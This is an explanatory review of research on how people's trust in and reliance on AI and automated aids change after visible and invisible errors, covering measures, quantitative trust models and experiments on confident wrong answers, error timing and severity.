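# How users' trust in AI falls and recovers after errors

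## What trust and reliance mean, and when an error is visible

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's attitude towards a system they depend on, the expectation that it will help them achieve their goals. This attitude changes with use. Trust in a navigation app, for example, grows over a month of good directions and falls after a wrong turn. Psychologists and engineers began measuring trust in machines in the late 1980s, in volunteers who ran simulated industrial plants. Researchers have since measured it in pilots, drivers, doctors and users of chatbots based on language models.

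People sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in automation*, a review whose terms much of the later research has adopted. In one, pilots failed to take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. In the other, paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) observe in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that nobody needs trust where the outcome is certain or makes no difference to them. Because trust is an attitude, it differs from reliance, which is what a person does with a system's output: accepting it, acting on it, or leaving the task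 to the system altogether.

Trust usually encourages reliance, but a person can have either without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who distrusts a bank advisor but still decides that following the advice is the best option. *Understanding Is Key* reviews experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to automatic control of low reliability when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand. They could do this without trusting the automation much, as long as they had even less confidence in their own control of the plant.

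Trust is an attitude, and it is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. A person can judge a system's overall reliability correctly and still not know which of its outputs to believe. Appropriate reliance means accepting each correct output and rejecting each wrong one. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

### Measures of trust and reliance

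The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. But such ratings can fail to reflect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed it was 0.425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave participants an aid for identifying colours. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ. Trust may not have changed,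 or the scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect the change.

Counting decisions measures reliance more directly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two common formulas. One is the agreement fraction, the number of decisions that match the AI's advice divided by the total number of decisions. This fraction can be high even when people don't rely on the AI. Suppose an AI answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person alone answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will on average be right on 48 and wrong on 8, so they will agree on 56 even if the person never reads the advice.

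The switch fraction deals with this overlap. Participants answer, see the AI's advice, then answer again, and the researcher divides the number of switches to the AI's answer by the number of initial disagreements. But many decisions outside the laboratory include no first answer, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that asking for a first answer may anchor the second. Neither fraction accounts for whether the AI was right, so a gullible person and a discerning one can have the same score.

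For numerical estimates, researchers mostly use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist puts the share of tumour cells in a tissue image at 40%, the AI says 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight is the 10-point shift divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it fully. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that this measure distinguishes people who moved close to the AI's answer because of the advice from people who were already close to it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people average the two numbers according to how precise they think each is, the weight divided by one minus the weight gives the precision they attribute to the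 AI relative to their own first guess. A weight of 0.5 then means that they consider the two equally precise, and a weight of 0.3 means that they consider the AI a little under half as precise as themselves.

People give advice less weight than their own judgement. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

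The formula breaks down, though, when the advice equals the first estimate, and it is unstable when the two are close. If the pathologist had started at 58%, a move to 63% after advice of 60% would score 2.5. Weights can also be negative, when somebody moves away from the advice. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, caution that clipping can hide how strongly advice influences people. Studies of advice typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, but *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that the mean may conceal a mixture of strategies. For example, the mean would be 0.3 if three people in ten adopted the advice completely and the other seven ignored it.

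Some experimenters measure trust with bets instead. A participant receives a small sum and may stake any part of it on the AI's answer being right, so a careless reply can lose them money. The size of the stake still depends on the participant's attitude to risk as well as their belief in the answer. At even odds, a person who wanted only to maximize expected winnings would stake everything if they thought the answer more likely right than wrong, and nothing otherwise. Someone who stakes half may be unsure of the AI or may just dislike gambling. A bet also covers only one answer, and people will bet heavily on the answer to an easy question even if they think the system is poor overall.

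### The right rate and the right cases

In the same example, the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the person in 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person knows the AI's record exactly, so their trust is perfectly calibrated. This doesn't mean they should follow the AI 80% of the time.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, users should not follow it in a random 80% of cases. Suppose they face 100 cases and are right 60% of the time on their own. In the 80 cases where they follow the AI, it is right 64 times. In the other 20, they use their own answer and are right 12 times. That makes 76 correct answers, four fewer than if they had followed the AI every time.

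| What the person does | Wrong advice accepted | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 60 |
| Follows in a random 80 cases | 16 | 76 |
| Always follows | 20 | 80 |
| Follows in exactly the 80 cases where the AI is right | 0 | 92 |

A person who follows the AI in the right cases gets 16 more answers right than one who follows it equally often but at random. When the cases are picked at random, each additional case given to the AI raises the expected score, so following it only some of the time makes no sense. Schemmer and colleagues conclude more generally that people who cannot detect the errors will be right most often if they always follow whichever is better on average, the AI or their own judgment. Holding back from a more accurate AI improves the expected score only if something about the case shows that this particular output is doubtful.

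The penalty is larger when overriding the AI means taking the opposite answer. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right in 70% of two-way decisions. A person who follows it in a random 70% of cases is right 58% of the time. Someone who follows it just as often could be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which cases they choose.

People do match rates like this. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true. Most of the rest responded to all of the alarms or none. Because the students had another task to do, ignoring some alarms was less clearly a mistake than it is in the example above.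 Researchers still dispute how general the habit is, and one paper is titled *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*.

The example also shows why "overreliance" should be interpreted carefully. The random follower gets 24 answers wrong, 16 by accepting bad advice and 8 through their own mistakes. Two thirds of the errors come from overreliance, yet without better information the only way to improve is to follow the AI more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction across published experiments. To address it, they separate the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom from the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

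Schemmer and colleagues also use two scores, which count only cases where either the person or the AI was right at first and the other was wrong. The first is the share of initially wrong answers that people corrected after right advice, and the second is the share of initially right answers that they kept despite wrong advice. When participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with plain AI advice, the scores were 30% and 72%. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that they resisted bad advice well but often failed to take good advice.

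A single score for appropriate reliance can also make a design look better than it is. The score can rise merely because people follow a mostly correct AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but they did not help participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which was not a reliable difference.

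### Visible and invisible errors

Always following the AI is the best policy only while the AI is more accurate than the person. If its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the person in the example would do better alone, but they would first have to notice the drop, which depends on whether they can see its errors. An error is visible once the user recognises it, and invisible if the user does not recognise it when deciding whether to rely on the output. An invisible error can therefore become visible later.

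Users notice an AI's error most quickly when they already know the right answer, or are fairly sure of it. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) models how people without feedback might judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them and how confident they are in their own answers. This method fails when the user and the advisor make the same mistake, because their agreement looks like confirmation. Wrong advice can also lead users to abandon a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's help. Wrong AI advice overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%.

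The consequences of an error are harder to dispute, but they can come late. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground.

The remaining way to discover an error is through outcome feedback, where users make a decision and then learn whether the AI's output was right. Experimenters can choose whether to provide it. Schemmer and colleagues told participants how they had done on two practice reviews but gave no feedback on the 16 that counted. Ordinary users mostly don't get outcome feedback either.

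A hallucination, plausible output from a language model that is false or unsupported by its source, can pass all three checks. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a historian's view of a minor treaty and receives a fluent paragraph that credits the historian with an opinion she never held. The student doesn't already know the historian's view, so prior knowledge doesn't help. The essay gets a decent mark, so there is no bad consequence, and the teacher doesn't look up the historian, so there is no feedback. Fluency makes the error even harder to notice. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. The student could still verify the output by checking it against another source, but people who doubt an output may not check it, and those who do may miss the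 mistake.

Such an error leaves the student's trust unchanged or slightly higher, since the chatbot seems to the student to have succeeded again. These errors are also hard to study. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and note that the usual measures assume an answer is simply right or wrong, which is often not the case for generated text. They add that most studies measure reliance in one-off interactions and seldom follow it as a system's performance changes. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers on trust calibration they surveyed.

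Three questions therefore need separate answers. When users see an error, does their trust fall gradually or all at once? Does it recover if the system then performs well, or if someone tries to repair it with an apology or an explanation? And when users can't see the errors, can they still rely on AI only where it is reliable?

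## How trust changes after each success and each failure

To find out whether trust falls gradually or all at once, researchers have to measure it after every trial, not just at the end of a session. John Lee and Neville Moray did this in an experiment published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control automatically or by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that the participants' trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

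### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray fitted an equation that links trust on one trial to trust on the trial before, to the plant's performance and to faults. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the coefficients:

trust now = 0.570 × trust before − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

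"Before" means on the previous trial. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance runs from 0 to 100, as a percentage of the best result the operator and the plant could achieve together. The fault term is 0 when the pump works, and a code from 1 to 4 for faults that average 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% of the pump's setting.

With these coefficients, a lasting fault makes trust fall sharply at first and then gradually. Suppose the pump develops a 35% fault but the plant's output doesn't fall. Trust drops by 0.740 × 4, or about 3.0 points, on the first trial. If the fault persists, the total loss grows to 3.5 points on the second trial and 3.8 on the third, and levels off at 4.1. If the pump works again on the second trial, trust is only 0.5 points below where it would have been on that trial, and 0.3 points below on the third. In practice output usually falls too, and every 10 points of lost performance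 lower trust by another 0.6 points. Lee (1992) found in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that brief and lasting faults both affected trust over several trials.

The equation has no separate term for a success. When there is no fault, trust moves 43% of the way towards a resting level on each trial, and that level depends on performance. The resting level is 9.1 for steady performance of 80 and 11.4 for steady performance of 100. Because 11.4 is above the scale's maximum, the equation can't be right near the top.

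The equation also implies a short memory. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding the trial before last did not improve the fit, so earlier trials matter only through the previous rating. Raeth and Reising, who were adapting the equation for fighter pilots, thought experienced pilots would remember more, so they replaced the previous trial with a weighted average of many trials. In their simulation of a mission with seven faults, trust fell to a low of 19% for a pilot with a long memory and 14% for a pilot with a short one. But the pilot with the long memory took 17 minutes longer to return to 90%. Although no real pilots took part, the results illustrate a trade-off that comes up again below: people who give more weight to old experience lose less trust after an error and regain it more slowly.

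In Lee's thesis, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Someone who has just lost trust is therefore more likely to catch the next fault than someone who has had a long run of successes. The equation takes the faults as given and does not account for this effect.

### How large the steps are

Two faults in 50 trials are too few to show how people respond to a system that errs regularly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found a similarly sharp fall in trust in 2012, but their participants also saw only one or two failures among 20 successes. Yang and colleagues wanted many more failures, so they tested 75 adults over 40 trials with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The participants first saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then did a four-minute writing task that made the pictures harder to remember. In each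 trial, they looked at two pictures and chose the one they thought they had seen before. The aid then recommended one of the two, and they chose again. After each trial, they learned whether their final choice was correct and marked their trust on a slider from 0 to 100. Since there were only two pictures, they could work out from this feedback whether the aid had been right.

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
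|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Every kind of failure changed trust more than any kind of success. In the cleanest comparison, which holds the participant's own answers constant, failures changed trust roughly three times as much as successes. When both of the participant's answers were right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. When both were wrong, a wrong recommendation lowered it by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6.

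The final outcome mattered after failures. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, trust fell 5.0 points if participants gave up a right answer for it, but only 3.7 if they kept their right answer. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. But the participants who ended up wrong had also followed the aid, so they may have resented being misled rather than reacted to the result itself. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. After right recommendations, a good final outcome made no reliable difference to trust.

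Participants also compared the aid's recommendation with their own unaided answer. This is an example of a contrast effect, in which a judgement shifts because of something else the person has just seen. A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant had first been wrong (1.9 points) than when they had been right (1.2 points). A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant had first been right and by 4.2 if they had been wrong, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Trust in a system therefore depends partly on the user's own ability, although some earlier researchers had assumed it didn't.

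The aid's overall reliability did not noticeably change how much trust rose after a success or fell after a failure. Less reliable aids lost more trust because they failed more often. Trust ended at 57 points with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

Trust tends to settle as people gain experience with a system, so a realistic model needs steps that change in size. If every success added 1.5 points and every failure took off 4.2, trust would eventually sink to zero for any aid that was right less than 74% of the time and climb to 100 for any better aid.

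### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. It helps to think of a as the evidence a person has that the system works, and of b as the evidence that it doesn't. Trust, T, is the average of the distribution:

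T = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds s to a, and each failure adds f to b. The starting values of a and b represent how much the person trusts the system before using it and how firmly they hold that trust. Researchers can estimate all four numbers for an individual from a series of trust ratings, then predict the person's trust from the system's successes and failures without asking for more ratings.

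The model reproduces three regularities that Yang and colleagues list. Trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before, failures change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises over repeated use. It stabilises because a and b keep growing, so each new event adds a smaller share to their total.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 8, b = 2, s = 1 and f = 4. Trust starts at 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. One failure raises b to 6, and trust falls to 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. Each success then raises a by 1. Trust regains about half the loss after five successes and the rest after 11 more, when a has reached 24 and trust is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80.

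The general number is easy to derive, because trust depends only on the ratio of a to b. After a failure and k successes, the ratio is (a + ks) ÷ (b + f). Trust is back where it started when this equals the old ratio:

(a + ks) ÷ (b + f) = a ÷ b

Multiplying out and cancelling gives ks = fa ÷ b. And since a ÷ b is the same as T ÷ (1 − T), where T is trust before the failure:

k = fT ÷ ((1 − T)s)

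The number rises steeply with trust. The table keeps the illustrative weights and starts each time with a + b = 10.

| Trust before the failure | Trust after it | Successes needed to return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 76 |

The formula does not include the length of the record, so long experience does not make recovery quicker. A person with ten times as much experience of the same quality has a = 80 and b = 20. A failure now lowers their trust only from 0.80 to 80 ÷ 104, or 0.77. They still need 16 successes to return to 0.80, because their long record reduces the effect of each success as well as the effect of the failure.

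In this formula, trust ends up matching reliability only if people weigh failures and successes equally. If trust of 0.80 takes 16 successes to recover from each failure, a system has to be right 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time, to keep trust at 0.80. With the same weights, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time would drift to 0.50.

### Surprise, or a bias against errors

The threefold difference in Yang and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that people weigh failures more heavily, because a person who weighed successes and failures equally would also produce much of it. When a and b are large compared with s and f, a failure lowers trust by about fT ÷ (a + b), and a success raises it by about s(1 − T) ÷ (a + b). If someone weighs both equally and their trust is already 0.75, it will therefore fall three times as far after a failure as it rises after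 a success. A success changes their trust less because they already expected the system to work.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust averaged about 0.7 at the end. At that level, equal weights would make a failure lower trust about 2.4 times as much as a success raises it. The observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1, so failures may carry modestly more weight. The final ratings also suggest this, since 57, 74 and 82 are all below the aids' actual reliabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%. If trust had settled by then, and if slider points can be read as percentages, failures would need between 1.4 and 2.0 times the weight of successes to produce those ratings. Both calculations are rough, but both point to a weight well below the fourfold one in the worked example. With a weight ratio between 1 and 2, recovery to 0.80 would take four to eight successes instead of 16.

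Models based on expectations build on this idea of surprise. In the simplest ones, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way from what the person expected to what happened. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, with trust at 0.80 and a fraction of one tenth, the same rule lowers trust by 0.08 after a failure and raises it by 0.02 after a success. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes, with an AI's advice either available while they decided or shown after a first judgement. The timing of the advice had no effect on how well they did. Computational modelling showed that people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed during the experiment according to their expectations of the AI's ability.

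In the Beta model, the effects of past events do not fade and their order makes no difference, so a failure on the first trial leaves trust at the same level at the end of the session as a failure on the last. Under a rule with a fixed fraction, recent events matter most. Lee and Moray's equation is closer to the fixed-fraction rule. In it, a severe fault ten trials ago would lower trust today by less than a hundredth of a point, provided that output had held up.

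Neither approach accounts for everything Yang and colleagues found. In the basic Beta model, a failure has the same effect regardless of whether the person had known the answer or followed the advice.

### Types of users

People also varied widely around these averages. In Yang and colleagues' data, trust fell by an average of 4.2 points after a wrong recommendation when the participant was wrong throughout, and the standard deviation between participants was also 4.2. Some people's trust must have barely changed, while others' fell by twice the average or more.

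Guo and Yang fitted their model to the ratings of 39 people who supervised four drones, and found three types of people. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" follows the model closely. The trust of "oscillators" swings much more than it should, and "disbelievers" have low trust throughout. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* found the same three types among people who made a series of decisions with a robot, and identified personal characteristics that help predict a person's type.

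A user's type helps predict how they will respond to an error. Oscillators behave as if they had little memory, so a long good record protects their trust much less than the Beta model implies. For disbelievers, the formula for recovery matters little because their trust is low to begin with. If it is 0.2 before a failure, a single success restores it even with the fourfold weight on failures, but only to 0.2.

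### Gradual change or sudden jumps

All of these models treat trust as continuous, whereas Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that people switch between a few separate levels. They gave 245 online workers seven facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 20 cases, the workers saw an AI's prediction, made their own decision and immediately learned whether it was correct. The AI was right in 15 cases. Workers gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

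Li and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, in which each person is always in one of several states that the researcher can't observe directly. The model includes the probability of starting in each state, given the person's background and the first case; the probability of moving from one state to any other, given the current case and the feedback on the last one; and the probability of accepting the AI's prediction in each state. Li and colleagues tried between two and six states and found that three fitted best. They named these low, medium and high trust according to how often people in them accepted the AI's predictions. They did not ask anybody about trust, so strictly speaking these are levels of willingness to rely on the AI.

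In this model, people in the high-trust state were 14.9 percentage points more likely to leave it after accepting wrong advice than after accepting right advice. About half of this difference came from moves to medium trust and half from drops straight to low trust. People changed state a little less often when mistakes had worse consequences. Oddly, people in the low-trust state were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to medium after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice. People in that state accept advice least often, so perhaps there were too few such cases for a good estimate.

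Li and colleagues compared the Markov model with five others by predicting the decisions of people whose data they had not used for fitting. One was a smooth model, in which trust moves part of the way towards the person's latest experience, the average of their past trust, and a level set by their demographics. Another assumed that people use the AI's recent accuracy to calculate the costs and benefits of accepting each prediction. The other three were general-purpose prediction methods. The Markov model predicted individual decisions best, and significantly better than the smooth model. The smooth model was sometimes just as good at predicting what share of all participants would rely on the AI in a given case.

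Average trust can appear to change gradually even when individuals' trust changes in sudden jumps. If 100 people have trust of 0.9 and an error drops 20 of them to 0.3 while the other 80 stay the same, the average falls to 0.78. A graph of the averages then shows a gentle decline that none of the 100 people experienced. Many published trust curves are such averages, so a gradual curve is weak evidence that each person's trust changes gradually.

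But the Markov model's success doesn't prove that people's trust jumps, either. The model is also more flexible than the smooth model in other ways, and lets the details of each case affect how trust changes. When Li and colleagues removed this effect, the model's predictions worsened less than when they removed the feedback on the previous case. The details are therefore probably not the main reason for its advantage, but a smooth model with the same information would make a fairer comparison.

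The other models are harder to compare because researchers have tested them on different things. In Lee's thesis, a time-series model of trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The fit is good, but the model includes a separate bias term for each operator, and the figures are for use of the automation rather than trust. Yang and colleagues report that the Beta model predicts trust ratings more accurately than earlier models. A slider rating can change by a single point, while a decision to accept or reject has only two values. This difference alone may make smooth models fit ratings better and models with jumps fit decisions better.

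### When following the AI backfires

The models differ most in what they predict after a single bad experience, where the user's own part in the error seems to matter. In Li and colleagues' model, people in the high state were 14.9 points more likely to leave that state after accepting wrong advice than after accepting right advice. When they had rejected the AI's prediction, the difference between wrong and right predictions was only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues' participants also lost the most trust when they gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation.

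*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in how much weight people gave to advice. In two experiments with 1,511 participants in total, people estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They estimated alone first, then revised their answers after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In half of the experimental conditions, they were told the actual outcome after each couple.

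Overall, feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, which makes sense for an AI that was usually better than its users. But part of the increase came from people who moved their answers past the AI's prediction, which gives a weight above 1. The share of answers that did this rose from 8.5% without feedback to 21.3% with it. The share that moved away from the AI's prediction also rose, from 3.2% to 6.6%. Feedback therefore made people's reactions more extreme in both directions, and it increased their reliance much more than their accuracy.

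Ahn and colleagues then examined how participants' experience with one couple affected their estimate for the next, in an exploratory analysis that needs replication. When moving towards the AI's prediction had made their estimate worse, participants gave the AI less weight for the next couple, and their errors on that couple grew. They relied on the AI less even though it was still more accurate than they were. Participants without outcome feedback showed no such drop, because they could not tell when following the AI had made their estimate worse.

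## How far visible errors lower trust, and which errors cost most

A visible error may not lower trust if the AI stated low confidence in its answer. In a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw an AI give many wrong answers with low confidence and still became more willing to stake money on their judgment of it.

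Each participant saw an AI's answers to 60 questions, each with the AI's confidence as a percentage. For each answer, they judged whether it was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, then learned whether they were right and won or lost their stake. The questions were invented and each left out a key fact, so nobody could know the answers or look them up, and the confidence figure was the only useful clue. When Dhuliawala and colleagues tried real trivia questions, participants looked up the answers to win more money.

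The AI was simulated. In the control group, it was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of the answers correctly. The control group judged 89% correctly, so they used the confidence figure almost as well as anyone could. Their bets rose above their starting level, even though the AI gave each of them about 18 wrong answers.

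Participants bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, so someone who was sure it was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A low bet therefore shows distrust of the confidence figure more than distrust of the answer.

### Confident wrong answers

A second group saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared each person's bets before and after the five wrong answers and found a drop of 1.4 cents.

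Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident wrong answers. The table shows the results, with earnings counted from question 19, when the wrong answers were over for every group.

| Confident wrong answers | Drop in own bets (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
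| 0 | – | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 (not significant) | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

One confident wrong answer had no significant effect on bets, but only 27 people were in that group, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected. The drop in bets grew with more wrong answers, up to five, and then levelled off. Earnings kept falling, however, because people who had seen more wrong answers also became worse at judging which answers to believe.

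A rough calculation shows how much of the loss comes from smaller bets and how much from worse judgement. If people bet the same amount whether their judgement is right or wrong, their average earnings are their bet times the difference between their shares of right and wrong judgements. After question 40, this gives 5.7 cents per question for the control group and 4.2 cents for the group with five wrong answers. Smaller bets account for about 1.2 cents of the 1.5-cent gap, and worse judgement for only 0.3 cents. By then this group could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group (90% against 92%), but they were still reluctant to bet on their judgement. For the group with nine wrong answers, the gap is 1.8 cents, of which about 1.1 cents comes from worse judgement.

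The average session lasted 6.7 minutes, so the experiment shows that distrust can outlast its cause by several minutes, but not whether it would last until the next day.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the opposite mismatch, in which the AI gave five right answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%. Bets fell again, but less. Money doesn't explain the difference, because a participant who goes by the confidence figure loses the bet in both cases. Dhuliawala and colleagues mention earlier findings that people are more sympathetic to those who underrate themselves, but are cautious about applying this to machines. The milder reaction still reduced participants' earnings to 4.2 cents per question from question 16 on, compared with 4.0 after confident wrong answers and 5.2 in the control group.

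Distrust also spread from one subject to another. Two more groups, with 62 people in total, were given a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, and the AI gave confident wrong answers in only one of the two subjects. Bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other fell by 0.53. People distinguished between the subjects, but their bets still fell more than half as much on the one where the AI had done nothing unusual. Caution about both subjects makes sense if the same fault affects both, but otherwise it may be a mistake.

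### Early and late errors

An error can do more damage when people have just started using a system. In the two experiments of *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a substantial error at the start led to a large and lasting drop in reliance on a predictive algorithm. After people had used the algorithm for a long time, an error reduced their reliance less, and only temporarily. The Beta model predicts the larger drop after an early error, since a new user has little other evidence to weigh against it. The timing made no significant difference when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

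In two other experiments, late errors did more damage, which seems to contradict this. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), 120 people operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour while an automatic system warned them of deer. The system was right about 95% of the time, making ten errors of one kind and one of the opposite kind. The ten errors were spread over the whole hour for some people and confined to the first or second half for others. When people rated their trust at the end, those who had seen the errors in the second half trusted the system least. This may be because the errors were fresher in their minds, or because half an hour without errors had raised their expectations. The design can't separate the two explanations.

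Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied both the timing and the severity of an AI's mistakes. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images and learned the correct answer after each one. In most groups the AI made one mistake, always flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, on the last image or at a random point. Other volunteers had rated its severity in advance. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

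| Severity | No error | Error on first image | Error at a random point | Error on last image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Minor | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

A severe mistake on the last image led to the lowest trust, but those participants gave their rating straight after seeing it. Participants who saw the mistake on the first image had since seen 13 correct classifications, and one of them wrote that the AI had gone from bad to a "surprisingly really good AI tool". *When Algorithms Err* tracked reliance after the error, while Freel and colleagues, like Sanchez, took a single rating at the end. An early error can therefore affect more of a person's decisions than a late one and still lower the final rating less.

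On a trust questionnaire given after a session, an AI will score better if its mistakes come early than if they come late, even with the same accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging outputs so that a session ends well.

### Severe and minor errors

Minor mistakes made no visible difference to trust in Freel and colleagues' experiment. Trust after a minor mistake was between 3.24 and 3.30, compared with 3.40 and 3.26 in the two groups that saw no mistake. The difference of 0.14 between those two groups suggests how much the averages vary by chance. A severe mistake lowered trust by more than that at every point in the sequence. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

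Freel and colleagues conclude that severe late mistakes matter more in the military setting. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake on the last image lowered trust significantly in the military setting (by 0.85 points) but not in the social media setting (by 0.55 points). Significance in only one setting does not show that the settings differ, and a direct test of whether severity and timing had different effects in the two settings found no sign that they did (p = 0.58). With only about 23 people per group, the experiment could not measure such a difference well.

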